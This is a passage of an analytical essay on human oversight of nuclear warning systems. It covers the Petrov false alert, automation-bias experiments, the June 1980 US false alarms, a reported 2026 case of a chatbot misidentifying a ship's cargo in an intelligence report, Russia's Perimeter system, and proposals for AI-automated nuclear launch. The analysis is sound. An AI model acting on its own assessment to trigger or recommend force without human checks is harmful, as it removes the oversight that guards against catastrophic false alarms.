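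In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a 2025 report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Shaw, Williams and colleagues warn that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient" if new technologies make the information people rely on less trustworthy. Even an officer with no bias toward machines would judge badly if all the available data were wrong.

Petrov was not in the loop by the strict definition, because the computer sent its "missile attack" signal up the chain of command without his approval, and he could only add his opinion. A launch did require approval from the Soviet leaders, but nobody has shown that the alarm reached them. The episode is therefore a good example of an officer correcting a machine, but it did not test the requirement for human approval that people cite it to defend.

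### Reliability and trust

Nina Miller applied the argument to Petrov in a 2021 post on the International Affairs blog. The more reliable a system is, the less its operators question it, so Petrov may have doubted Oko because it was new and faulty. If so, Oko's poor record helped protect the Soviet Union that night, and a better system with the same rare flaw might have been more dangerous.

For example, using invented numbers, suppose that a warning system raises ten false alerts a year and its operators wrongly accept one in 20 of them, or one every two years. Engineers then improve the system until it raises only one false alert a year. The operators, who now rarely see it fail, become less vigilant and accept half of its false alerts. They still accept one every two years, because the share they accept has risen tenfold while the number of false alerts has fallen tenfold.

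Not all of this deference is bias, because it is reasonable to trust a machine more as it improves. But operators learn about a warning system's reliability mostly from nights when nothing happens. The sensor in the earlier example was right on 99.9 percent of nights, yet any single alert had only about a one percent chance of being real. An officer who had watched that sensor perform well for years could easily assume that an alert was 99.9 percent likely to be real.

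Petrov's explanations only partly support Miller's reading. He did distrust Oko because it was new and had malfunctioned. But the reason he gave most often was that nobody would start a war with five missiles, and that would have applied just as well to a warning from a system with a perfect record. It is impossible to know whether he would have thought of that reason, or trusted it, if he had been using a more reliable system.

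### The lumberjack effect

Researchers who study how people work with machines have found a related pattern called the lumberjack effect, because taller trees have farther to fall. More automation improves results while it works, but leaves people worse at the task when it fails. In a typical experiment, participants monitor an industrial process or control simulated aircraft with varying amounts of automated help. In some, the help then stops without warning and participants have to continue by hand.

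Together, eighteen such experiments show the trade-off fairly clearly. On a scale from −1 to +1, the degree of automation had an average correlation of +0.51 with routine performance, across the 16 experiments that measured it, and −0.34 with performance after a breakdown, across nine. These are correlations between rankings, so they show the direction and consistency of the effect but not how much worse people became.

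The trade-off was sharpest when a system went from analyzing information to choosing what to do. In six experiments that compared systems on either side of that line, the correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, although the second figure appears to rest on only two experiments. Among the four steps of a nuclear response, the line falls between assessment and decision. The finding gives some support to the common policy position that software may help assess an alert but should not recommend or select the response.

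Most of the participants in these experiments were students, and the breakdowns were usually obvious. In 1983, Oko kept running but issued a false missile warning with a high reliability rating. Research on automation bias comes closer to that situation.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice from a machine, as Petrov would have done by confirming the launches. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as an officer might if the system failed to detect a real missile. The Petrov story draws attention to the first kind, but a person checking the system has to guard against both.

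A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), bears directly on Miller's argument. In the research it covered, people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

Kahn and her coauthors also ran one of the few experiments with a military sample. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or an enemy. They had seven or ten seconds for each picture, and some pictures hid part of the aircraft. After answering, they usually received a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst. The instructions described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The recommendation was sometimes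 wrong, and the cadets could keep their answer or change it.

The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had done the same task in 2022. The table shows how often each group changed its answer.

| Recommendation came from | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| A human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| An extensively tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
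| An adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public, and they paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, which the public hardly did. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest that military education may help. This finding gives some support to relying on trained officers.

But the cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77 percent of the aircraft in the practice rounds, while the public identified 52 percent, little better than chance. People who know the answer have less reason to take advice, so the cadets' skill at recognizing aircraft may explain the gap more than resistance to automation does. Changing an answer was also not always a mistake, since some of the advice was right. The researchers counted automation bias separately, as switching to wrong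 advice from the AI in rounds where participants could have checked the answer themselves.

Neither group treated the AI very differently from the human analyst. Apparent deference to machines may partly be deference to advisers in general. In Hoffman's account, the duty officer who took Petrov's first call accepted the report of a false alarm without asking for a reason. The officer might have accepted a report of a real attack just as readily.

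The experiment also had participants commit to an answer before they received any advice, whereas Petrov, at the warning center, saw the word "launch" in red letters before he had formed any view. People are often reluctant to go back on a stated view, so the experiment may understate how strongly a machine's assessment influences people when it comes first.

The public sample came from a larger survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries (Horowitz and Kahn 2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*). Automation bias was most common among people who knew a little about AI and less common among those who knew more. A brief introduction to AI could therefore make officers trust it more without improving their judgment.

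Tao's experiment, described earlier, is the closest to a nuclear decision, and its result was less reassuring. People launched first strikes much more often when an AI system reported an attack.

Accidents are harder to interpret than experiments. Kania cites two friendly-fire incidents in 2003 involving the US Army's Patriot air defense system, and the 1988 case in which the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. She writes that the ship's Aegis system wrongly identified the airliner as a fighter and that the crew trusted it too much. But Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. If the second account is correct, the crew killed 290 people because they overrode the machine, unlike Petrov, who was right to distrust his warning system.

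### The false alerts of June 1980

The American false alerts of June 1980 show in more detail how officers behave when a warning display is wrong. Podvig reconstructs them in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* from declassified documents and a Senate report by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater. The accounts differ on some times and other details.

NORAD in Colorado received data from all the early-warning satellites and radars. The other three command centers involved were the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and its alternate in Maryland. They received direct data only from the sensors that could detect missiles launched from submarines, but they also had a display that was supposed to show NORAD's analysis of all the data. On the night of 3 June, the display did not match the direct data available to their duty officers.

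When a center detected a possible threat, the officers held a conference call at one of three levels. The lowest, the missile display conference, was routine. Officers held 1,500 to 2,000 a year in 1979 and 1980, and judged fewer than 100 a year to be potentially threatening to North America. The next level, the threat assessment conference, brought in senior commanders up to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and could lead to the launch of airborne command posts. The highest level, the missile attack conference, brought in the president, and nobody had ever called one.

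All of those routine conferences followed a real physical signal. Faults in computers or communications equipment were much rarer. NORAD put them at two or three a year, and did not record them before June 1980. The officers therefore had constant practice judging real signals but almost none recognizing equipment faults.

The sequence on 3 June began at about 2:25 a.m. in Washington.

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
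|---|---|
| 0 | The Strategic Air Command's display shows two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later 200 |
| 2 | The Strategic Air Command orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 3 | NORAD gives the all-clear, since no sensor has detected anything |
| 4 | The Strategic Air Command has the crews shut down the engines but stay aboard |
| 6 | Its display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
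| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 15 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 24 | The Pentagon duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD issues a formal "no" |
| 32 | The conference ends |
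| 33 | The Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

At one point after the first conference began, a display showed 220 missiles as having already landed. The officers could have disproved this from the fact that they were still alive and the telephones worked.

The cause was the faulty chip described earlier. It had already malfunctioned on 28 May, when displays at two centers showed 2,020 and 9,000 missiles for about six seconds. The officers did not act on the displays, and NORAD began a technical investigation. After 3 June, NORAD restored that night's computer configuration to try to reproduce the error.

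The error returned on 6 June. The Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to start their engines, two minutes after the first false display. The Pentagon called a conference at about the same time and ended it two minutes later, after NORAD again issued a formal "no". The Strategic Air Command stayed on alert for another 13 minutes.

### Procedures and people

Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything." The officers had satellite and radar data that contradicted the display, yet they gave the display a lot of weight. He sees no good reason for either of the missile display conferences, and even less for the threat assessment conference on 3 June. According to the Senate report, all the command posts were by then convinced the data were wrong, and the duty officer raised the level of the call to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there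 was no threat. Podvig considers this explanation far too generous.

In Podvig's view, the officers followed the checklist over their own judgment. It had steps for responding to missiles on the display, but none for an officer who thought the display was broken. The assumption behind it, that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute, also shaped what the officers regarded as sound judgment. Podvig asks readers to imagine that the screen had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI instead of random numbers. An officer who doubted it could still call NORAD, but that would not help if NORAD did not know how the software had reached its answer.

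Another, more favorable reading is that people stopped both alerts. NORAD gave its first all-clear within three minutes on 3 June, and nobody called the conference that would have brought in the president. The bombers stayed on the ground. The Senate report described the order to send the crews to their aircraft as "not an untoward move", and Podvig grants that it was arguably reversible and had no escalatory potential of its own. A fully automatic system with the display as its only input would have had no basis for stopping where the officers did.

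The two readings are mostly compatible because they measure success differently. The officers avoided starting a war both times, but they did rather badly on 3 June if success means promptly rejecting an obvious error. The error was obvious because the numbers changed erratically and the sensors showed nothing. In 1983 the false signal came from a sensor and stayed consistent, which made it harder to reject. The 1980 officers were slow to reject an easier false alarm, so their success is little evidence of how they would have handled Petrov's.

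In the second alert, people acted on their experience of the first where the procedure left them room to do so. The Pentagon's conference lasted 18 minutes on 3 June and two on 6 June, presumably because the officers had learned to suspect the display. The Strategic Air Command, whose procedure called for an immediate response, reacted as quickly the second time as the first, although it already knew that the system was producing false messages.

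### The Chinese ship

A more recent error involved AI directly. In September 2026, CNN reported that a false intelligence report had nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war." It had circulated across the military that spring, during the war with Iran, and stated that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, 2026). American forces prepared to intercept the ship but called off the operation after officials found that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026).

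Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) adds that the analyst worked at Special Operations Command Pacific and had asked the chatbot to analyze the ship's manifest. *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a newsletter's retelling of the CNN story, reports that the analyst used AI again to write up the conclusion as a standard intelligence report. Officers learn to treat that format as a sign that someone has vetted the contents, so if this account is right, the software produced both the error and the appearance that a person had checked it.

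The story relies on anonymous sources, and US Central Command did not immediately comment. CNN did not say what the ship was carrying or where it was going, and the name of the chatbot is not public. It is also unclear how officials discovered the error, and whether the officers who planned the boarding knew that AI had contributed to the report. The claim that the incident almost started a war is one source's opinion, and China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest.

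In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias. He writes that people who call for a human in the loop presumably have someone like Petrov in mind, but that the analyst who passed on the machine's error was also a human in the loop. Keating repeats the version in which Petrov did not alert his superiors, which the evidence contradicts.

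That label may be premature, because nobody outside the military knows what other evidence the analyst had or whether the analyst looked for any. The error could have been ordinary carelessness. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She said AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see its sources.

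As in June 1980, people stopped the error. Other officials examined the report and cancelled the operation, though apparently only after military aircraft had taken off. Keating's argument works well against the idea that one person's involvement makes a system safe, but less well against human review in general, because further human review prevented the boarding.

He also cites cases in which review seems to have failed. *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli outlet, reported that Israeli personnel in Gaza often served as a "rubber stamp" for a targeting system called Lavender, although it was wrong in as many as 10 percent of cases. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the fault lay less in the operators' bias than in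 a rule their commanders had set, which is close to Podvig's point about procedures.

### What could make a human check work

Critics of the human in the loop want conditions that let the person catch errors, and they rarely propose removing the person. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recommend a combination of training, design and organizational processes. Kania suggests specialized careers for operators and several independent ways of checking a system's output. The incidents of 1980, 1983 and 2026 give some indication of how far particular remedies might help.

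Giving people more time is the most obvious way to make human review more effective. In 1983 waiting helped because radar would soon be able to contradict the satellites. Time helped much less on 3 June 1980, when the decisive evidence was available within three minutes but the officers took half an hour to act on it fully, and raised the alert level after 24 minutes. Extra time is therefore most valuable when new evidence will arrive and the procedure does not require officers to take further steps toward readiness while they wait. Pressure for speed reduces the time available for review. Keating notes that American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war with the help of the Maven targeting system. If one team had reviewed them all over 24 hours, it would have had less than a minute and a half for each.

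Independent data helped, or would have helped, in all three cases. NORAD could reject the 1980 warnings quickly because it had the sensor data. But the Strategic Air Command also had direct data on submarine-launched missiles and still ordered crews to start their engines. Officers need a rule for which source prevails when two disagree, such as never trusting a summary display over the sensors it summarizes. For a written report, the equivalent is a record of each claim's source and of which parts software produced. With such a record, an officer reading the report on the Chinese ship could have checked the manifest.

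Officers could also record their own assessment of the raw data before they see the machine's conclusion. The West Point participants worked in this order and mostly kept their first answers. This would take time, and it would not suit a system that detects things no person could find. But for an alert like Petrov's, an officer could have spent the first minute looking at the telescope picture without knowing that the computer rated the warning as highly reliable.

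Training with false alarms addresses Miller's problem most directly, because it exposes operators to failures that almost never occur in a reliable machine. With two or three equipment faults a year and, say, five crews sharing the watch, each crew would see a fault about once every two years, whereas monthly drills would make faults familiar. The shorter conference on 6 June suggests that even one recent false alert can make officers quicker to reject the next, although by then they also knew that this system was faulty.

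The drills would also have to include realistic attacks, or officers would learn to dismiss every warning. Instructors should score both kinds of error and vary the number of missiles, so that "only five" does not become an automatic reason for disbelief. They should also keep the exercises off the live system, where a drill could itself cause a false alert, as a training tape did in the United States in November 1979.

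Podvig's most specific suggestion is a checklist option for an officer who thinks "I don't trust this thing and have no idea why it behaves like this." The 1980 officers had no such option and apparently did not feel free to invent one. By his later estimate, Petrov thought the odds were even, but he reported a false alarm without qualification. The option would have let him report his uncertainty, and it could have triggered a check of other sensors without raising the readiness of any forces.

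A report of doubt would not always be an improvement. The duty officer above Petrov received a clear answer and accepted it. If Petrov had said only "I do not trust this," he would have left the decision to people who knew less about Oko than he did, and their response would have depended on the default for uncertain warnings. Expressing doubt is safe where the default is to wait for more evidence, as it probably was in the Soviet Union in 1983. Under launch on warning, leaders would still have to choose within minutes, and some might treat the doubt as a reason to prepare for the worst.

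Permission to question machines also means little if officers expect to suffer for using it. Petrov received a reprimand after the inquiry, though officially not for his decision. A military that wants its officers to question machines would need to protect those who do so in good faith, even when they turn out to be wrong. That protection is hard to promise in nuclear warning, where dismissing a real attack could leave a country unable to retaliate.

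None of these measures would help much if an adversary targeted the officers themselves. Shaw and colleagues warn that commercial data and AI could let an attacker identify people with nuclear responsibilities and deceive, harass or extort them individually through private messages. An officer who had received convincing false news of a war that evening would come to the next alert already thinking an attack much more likely. Separate sensors would not correct that belief, but a second officer with different sources of information might.

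## Automated warning, automated launch and the Perimeter system

Proposals to automate nuclear command usually remove people from some steps but not others, so the effect of a false alert depends on who remains. The phrase "a machine in Petrov's place" can mean a program that took over his console or one that could fire missiles, though the first would have had far less power.

Of the four steps of a nuclear response, the Soviet Union had automated only detection and the first part of assessment by 1983. *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, a post on the blog Russian Defense Policy, gives retired Russian colonel Mikhail Timoshenko's account of the final step. The leaders' order lit up on a panel in front of the missile crews, who then turned their keys and pressed their launch buttons. Petrov had no authority over this step.

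### Three ways to replace Petrov

An *automated officer* would have done only Petrov's job, which was to check the M-10's result at Serpukhov-15 and report to the next command post whether the attack was real. If it had wrongly confirmed the attack, officers at the three higher command posts could still have rejected the alarm, and Soviet procedure would probably have prevented a launch even if they had accepted it.

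*Automated assessment* would have replaced the officers at all four command posts and left only the decision to the leaders. If the programs had waited for radar data, they would have dropped the alarm some 12 to 22 minutes after it began. If they had all relied on the satellite, they would all have confirmed the alarm within seconds, and the leaders would have joined their conference call believing that every level of command had confirmed an attack. They might well have issued the preliminary command. Podvig and Blair disagree about whether the leaders would then have waited for explosions, and probably nobody on the call would have known how Oko normally behaved.

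*Automated launch* would have fired the missiles on a satellite alarm without human approval. In the Petrov episode, it would have started a nuclear war shortly after midnight, either at the first reported launch or a few minutes later, when the message changed to "missile attack." To build such a system, the Soviet Union would have had to remove safeguards, including the need for a preliminary command.

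| System | People who remain | Result if the program believed the false alert | Wording that assumes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated officer | Officers at three command posts, leaders, launch crews | False confirmation; launch unlikely | A computer would have followed protocol and confirmed the attack |
| Automated assessment | Leaders and launch crews | Leaders hear of a confirmed attack; launch possible | A machine would have convinced Soviet leaders to fire |
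| Automated launch | Nobody, once it is on | Nuclear war | With an AI in control, the alert would have started a war |

Writers often move between these systems without noting the difference. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, says it is at the least uncertain whether an AI would have reached Petrov's decision. That point concerns an automated officer, but the article is about a proposal for automated launch. Tegmark's protocol-following computer is also an automated officer, while Hendrycks and colleagues mean something like automated launch when they put an AI "in control." Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, argue that the next person in a situation like Petrov's might trust the machine. Their argument keeps the human officer in place and depends entirely on automation bias.

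The episode is close to conclusive evidence against launching automatically on satellite data. A false alarm would have been the only condition for firing, so there is no need to guess how Soviet leaders would have behaved. The episode is weaker evidence against automating only the duty officer's role, because that would have removed one of several checks, though perhaps the best-informed one.

Automated assessment and automated launch differ less when leaders have little time. A president with three minutes to decide, and nobody to question about the data, may accept whatever the programs report. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military technology, told Field that automation bias creates a risk that "the Petrov of the future doesn't use his judgment," or that there is no Petrov. Leaders could still make the formal decision, but without most of the human judgment that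 protected them in 1983.

### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union did build a system that came closer to automated launch. The purpose of Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, was to secure retaliation if an American attack had killed the leadership or cut it off from its forces. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* relays a description from Valery Yarynich, the retired officer whose book Podvig cites, who helped build it. Combined with the account by Schwartz and Horowitz, it gives the following sequence:

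1. **Activation.** Officials switched the system on in a crisis. Hoffman's book, as quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, says that "higher authority" would do this if it feared a nuclear attack.
2. **Detection of explosions.** The system monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs that a nuclear weapon had exploded on Soviet territory.
3. **Check for contact.** If the sensors indicated an explosion, the system tested its communications link to the leaders. While the link worked, the decision stayed with them.
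4. **Transfer of authority.** If the link was dead, the system treated the leaders as dead too and passed launch authority to duty officers in a protected bunker.
5. **Command rockets.** The officers launched rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As these flew over the country, they broadcast launch orders to the missiles that had survived.

In this account, Perimeter automatically assessed whether an attack had destroyed the leadership and automatically delivered the order, but people made the decision in between. The conditions closely resemble those that the preliminary command set for the reserve command post in Podvig's account.

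The sources disagree about how many people sat in the bunker. Field gives three officers, as does Beudot in the history journal article *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarizing a 2009 article in Wired, describes a single man with a launch button. The number matters because a lone officer would have no one to argue with.

### Documented and disputed features

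The command rockets are the best-documented part of Perimeter. Engineers tested the equipment against the effects of nuclear explosions, including at the Novaya Zemlya test site, and completed work on the rocket by March 1982, according to Military Review's *System "Perimeter"*. In a November 1984 test, a command rocket took off and an order went out to launch an R-36M, a heavy intercontinental missile. A Russian news agency report translated by Russian Defense Policy describes Perimeter as part of a larger system that also included mobile command rockets and an airborne command post with an antenna eight kilometers long. All of this equipment was meant to get an order through if the ordinary channels failed.

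Sources agree less about the sensors. Russian Defense Policy notes that some writers believe the Soviet Union considered including them but never did. If those writers are right, Perimeter was essentially a very robust radio, and people would have had to establish that an attack had occurred.

At the other extreme, Timoshenko claims that Perimeter assessed the situation and made decisions independently. He writes that the command rockets would take off once the sensors had reliably confirmed a mass nuclear strike and the system had lost contact with the main command posts of the missile forces. The surviving missiles would then launch automatically, without any action by their crews. Even in his version, though, many conditions could block the system. Yarynich's account, in which the system was not totally automatic, deserves more weight because he worked on it, whereas Timoshenko's source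 of knowledge is unclear.

Perimeter's present status is also uncertain. Timoshenko writes that Russia took it off duty in June 1995 at American insistence. But General Viktor Yesin, chief of the main staff of Russia's missile forces in the mid-1990s, said in 2018 that Perimeter was functioning and had even been improved. His statement is later and comes from a more senior source. However, Warrior Maven points out that he didn't explain what he meant by "functioning" or "improved." He could have meant only that Russia had modernized the rockets.

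An article in War on the Rocks, an American defense website, mentions media reports that Perimeter now uses AI. The reports may be true, but a general's remark that the old system has improved is not evidence that it uses AI. The significance would also depend heavily on what the AI did. Using it to choose the best radio frequency would change little, but using it to decide whether the leadership was dead would automate the most dangerous part of the assessment.

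### Why the 1983 alert could not have triggered it

Perimeter was not yet in service on the night of the false alert. Military Review dates its entry into service to January 1985, about 15 months later, and Beudot also gives 1985. *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) places it more loosely in the late 1980s. Some confusion is understandable, because testing began in 1979 and the rocket was ready before the false alert.

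An active Perimeter, even in Timoshenko's fully automatic version, would not have reacted to the satellite alarm either. None of these accounts includes a satellite warning among the system's triggers. It required nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and a broken link to the leadership, but there were no explosions and the telephones worked that night. At most, the alert could have frightened the leaders into switching Perimeter on. It would then have detected no explosions, and the decision would have stayed with them.

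The Petrov episode therefore cannot show that Perimeter was unsafe. But a different set of errors could have made it fail if it was already on, some event registered on the sensors as a nuclear attack, and the link to the leaders failed at about the same time. The table applies the reported conditions to four kinds of event.

| Event | Would the sensors read it as a nuclear explosion? | Could it cut contact with the leaders? |
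|---|---|---|
| Strong earthquake | Seismic sensors might; radiation sensors would not | Yes, if it damaged the lines |
| Large meteor exploding in the air | Pressure and seismic sensors might; radiation sensors would not | Yes, if it damaged the lines |
| Accidental explosion of a Soviet warhead, or a single bomb from another attacker | Yes, correctly | Yes, especially near Moscow |
| Test data or forged signals in the live system | Yes, if they covered every sensor | Yes, if an attacker or a fault also blocked the link |

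Whether a meteor could pass for a nuclear explosion depends on the sensors. Beudot lists seismic, light and pressure data, and a large meteor can produce all three. With the radiation sensors that Yarynich and most other sources describe, a meteor could be told apart from a nuclear explosion. Corroboration would then protect against false alarms from meteors as it does against those from sunlight.

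A single bomb in Moscow is the most troubling case because every input would be true. There would have been a nuclear explosion and the leaders might be dead, but the conclusion that the United States had launched a general attack would be false. Better sensors would not prevent this error, but a rule requiring many explosions would, and Timoshenko's phrase "mass nuclear strike" suggests that such a rule may have existed.

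The two conditions would also protect much less than they appear to if they shared a cause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a crisis brings a one in 1,000 chance of a false detection and a one in 100 chance that the link to the leaders fails. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both is one in 100,000. But if whatever causes the false detection also breaks the link half the time, the chance of both rises to one in 2,000.

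The officers in the bunker would then be the last check, and in some ways they would be in a worse position than Petrov. He could telephone his superiors and look for a flare in the telescope picture, whereas they would have received authority because nobody answered. But they would have less reason to hurry. Petrov's superiors would have had to act before impact to save their missiles from a first strike, while the bunker officers would command weapons that had already survived one. If no further explosions followed, they could wait and keep trying to reach someone.

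### How automatic retaliation might prevent a hasty launch

WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes two Soviet sources, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, who told Wired that Perimeter's builders wanted to restrain their own side, or, in Zheleznyakov's words, "to cool down all these hotheads." They explained that Soviet leaders would have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning if they knew that retaliation was certain.

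In the threshold formula given earlier, guaranteed retaliation reduces *M*, the harm from dismissing a real attack. If *M* and *F* started equal and retaliation cut *M* to a ninth of its original value, the threshold for acting on an alert would rise from 50 to 90 percent. A leader who shared Petrov's later estimate of even odds would then have had an estimate far below that threshold.

On this argument, a working Perimeter would have made the 1983 alert less dangerous, which makes it harder to use the Petrov episode against the system. Perimeter might have weakened the pressure that Blair thought would drive Soviet leaders to fire, even if it was kept secret. The doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* fails to deter an attack because the Soviet Union has not told anyone about it, but a secret system can still reassure the leaders who own it. Timoshenko writes that the United States learned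 of Perimeter only in 1993, so reassurance may have been its main effect for its first eight years.

The claim that Perimeter reduced the pressure to launch early has weaknesses. Yarynich and Zheleznyakov gave this explanation long afterward, and people who build such a system have an obvious reason to describe it as a calming influence. More importantly, Perimeter could guarantee that a launch order would reach the missiles, but not that any missiles would survive to receive it. Yesin himself said that by the time Perimeter worked, Russia would have few weapons left. Perimeter could reassure leaders who feared for their own lives or their communications, but those who feared for the missiles would still have wanted to launch early.

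A leader who trusts the system may also become bolder in other ways. The War on the Rocks article cites the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that the more automatic a response is, the less an enemy gains by testing the other side's resolve. This could shorten a crisis, but it could also encourage a country that has such a system to start one.

The Institute for Law & AI suggests that if advanced AI made it easier to assassinate a president or disable a nuclear arsenal, more states might build dead-hand systems. Their motive, like the Soviet Union's, would be fear that a first strike could prevent them from retaliating.

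### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI. They were concerned that newer weapons leave less time to respond, which they call attack-time compression. Soviet bombers took hours to arrive, land-based missiles about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles about 15. Lowther and McGiffin quote an engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might take six minutes. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive without warning and destroy the communications a president would use to order retaliation.

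They considered four remedies. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, prepare to strike first if intelligence showed that an enemy was about to attack, or place missiles near its adversaries so that they faced the same time pressure and agreed to negotiate. The fourth remedy was the AI system. The president would choose in advance how to respond to each kind of attack, and the system would detect an attack, select the approved response and direct it.

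Despite the article's title, this design differs from Perimeter in what could trigger it. Perimeter waited for explosions and the loss of the leadership. The American system would act on "its own assessment of the inbound threat," so, as Field observes, it would not necessarily wait for a detonation. It is the automated launch system described above, with better sensors and a range of responses, and a false alert like the one in 1983 could set it off.

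The proposed automation can shorten the time it takes to choose a response and send an order, but it cannot make evidence arrive sooner. In 1983, a program that decided one second after the alarm would have had only the satellite data. With a six-minute missile flight, there may be no second source to wait for, and a faster decision would be based on less evidence.

Lowther and McGiffin were more hesitant in their article than its title suggests. They acknowledged that AI has numerous failures, that a machine cannot learn nuclear war by repetition as it can learn the board game Go, and that AI might be best suited to helping people detect an attack and choose a planned response. They also wrote that their main concern was not which remedy the country adopted. The article therefore contains a modest proposal for decision support and a radical one for automated launch, and critics responded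 to the proposal for automated launch.

In October, Lowther (2019) complained in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that critics had turned the article into a straw man. He stressed that AI was one of four options and that he wanted to draw attention to an aging command system. He also argued that the limits of AI in 2019 might not last, and that critics demanded perfection from machines even though people make mistakes under stress too. Nuclear safety, in his view, had always depended on layers of protection rather than perfect individuals, and any AI would need the same layers.

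The point about layers is sound and fits the events of 1983, when several command posts stood above Petrov, but it counts against the most radical version of the proposal. Lowther expected time pressure to change the usual order of "detect, decide, direct" to "decide, detect, direct." A president who decides before detection has settled only how to answer a real attack. The machine would then determine whether a particular alert was real, which was the question Petrov faced, and no human would check the result.

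### O'Brien's reply

Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, answered the original article in September 2019 with *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien 2019), which denies that the threat had changed enough to require such a system. Over a long flight, Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives leaders more time, although they would know less about where it would land. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo could threaten coastal cities but could hardly reach a bomber base in Nebraska. Cruise missiles launched from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but one the United States had already faced for decades.

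Lowther's October article rejects this assessment of the new weapons without addressing the point about speed. O'Brien has the better case on glide vehicles. He is less persuasive on cruise missiles, because a long-standing vulnerability can still be exploited, and Lowther and McGiffin could reply that the country had been lucky.

O'Brien's second objection is that the data could be unreliable. An adversary would try to flood American sensors with misleading information before a war, and would attack the sensors and communications during one. A Go program always has the exact position of every stone, but a nuclear command system might be unable to determine whether a silent sensor had failed, been attacked or simply detected nothing. O'Brien admits that people would struggle with this too. His doubts about how well computers handle ambiguity were more persuasive in 2019 than they are now,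 but even a very capable program cannot recover information it never received.

He does not oppose all automated assessment. He gives the example of the *Aleksandrovsk*, a Soviet cargo ship that American intelligence photographed in 1962, first loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. Software that connected them sooner would have warned American leaders, who were planning to bomb and invade the island, that it probably held nuclear warheads. That warning would have supported restraint, and the software would not have needed any power to launch weapons.

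O'Brien prefers to prepare for a dead or unreachable president with mobile command posts, backup communications and midair refueling for the president's aircraft. He also suggests giving submarine commanders a letter of last resort, which contains a leader's orders in case the government is destroyed. The letter would serve much of Perimeter's purpose without software, and a person would still judge whether the government had been destroyed.

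Horowitz gave Field a related reason to doubt that the United States would automate a launch. A country confident that enough of its forces would survive can tolerate a shorter warning time, because it can retaliate later. Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on a second strike means accepting a first one, with many American deaths. That is true, but automated launch would not prevent those deaths either, because it cannot stop warheads already in flight. Firing back early can only save American weapons and communications and perhaps destroy some enemy forces still on the ground. The proposal's main benefit is deterrence, and that benefit has to be large enough to justify the added risk of accidental war.

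At a 2025 conference reported in TWZ's *This Is How the Military Wants AI to Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, U.S. Air Force and Space Force officers described ways AI could support nuclear command, but insisted that a machine alone would never decide to use nuclear weapons.

### Automated threats as a means of coercion

A government might also automate launch to make its threats more believable. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite destruction. A computer would carry out the threat regardless of the consequences unless someone programmed it to take them into account. By handing it the decision, a leader could give up the ability to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

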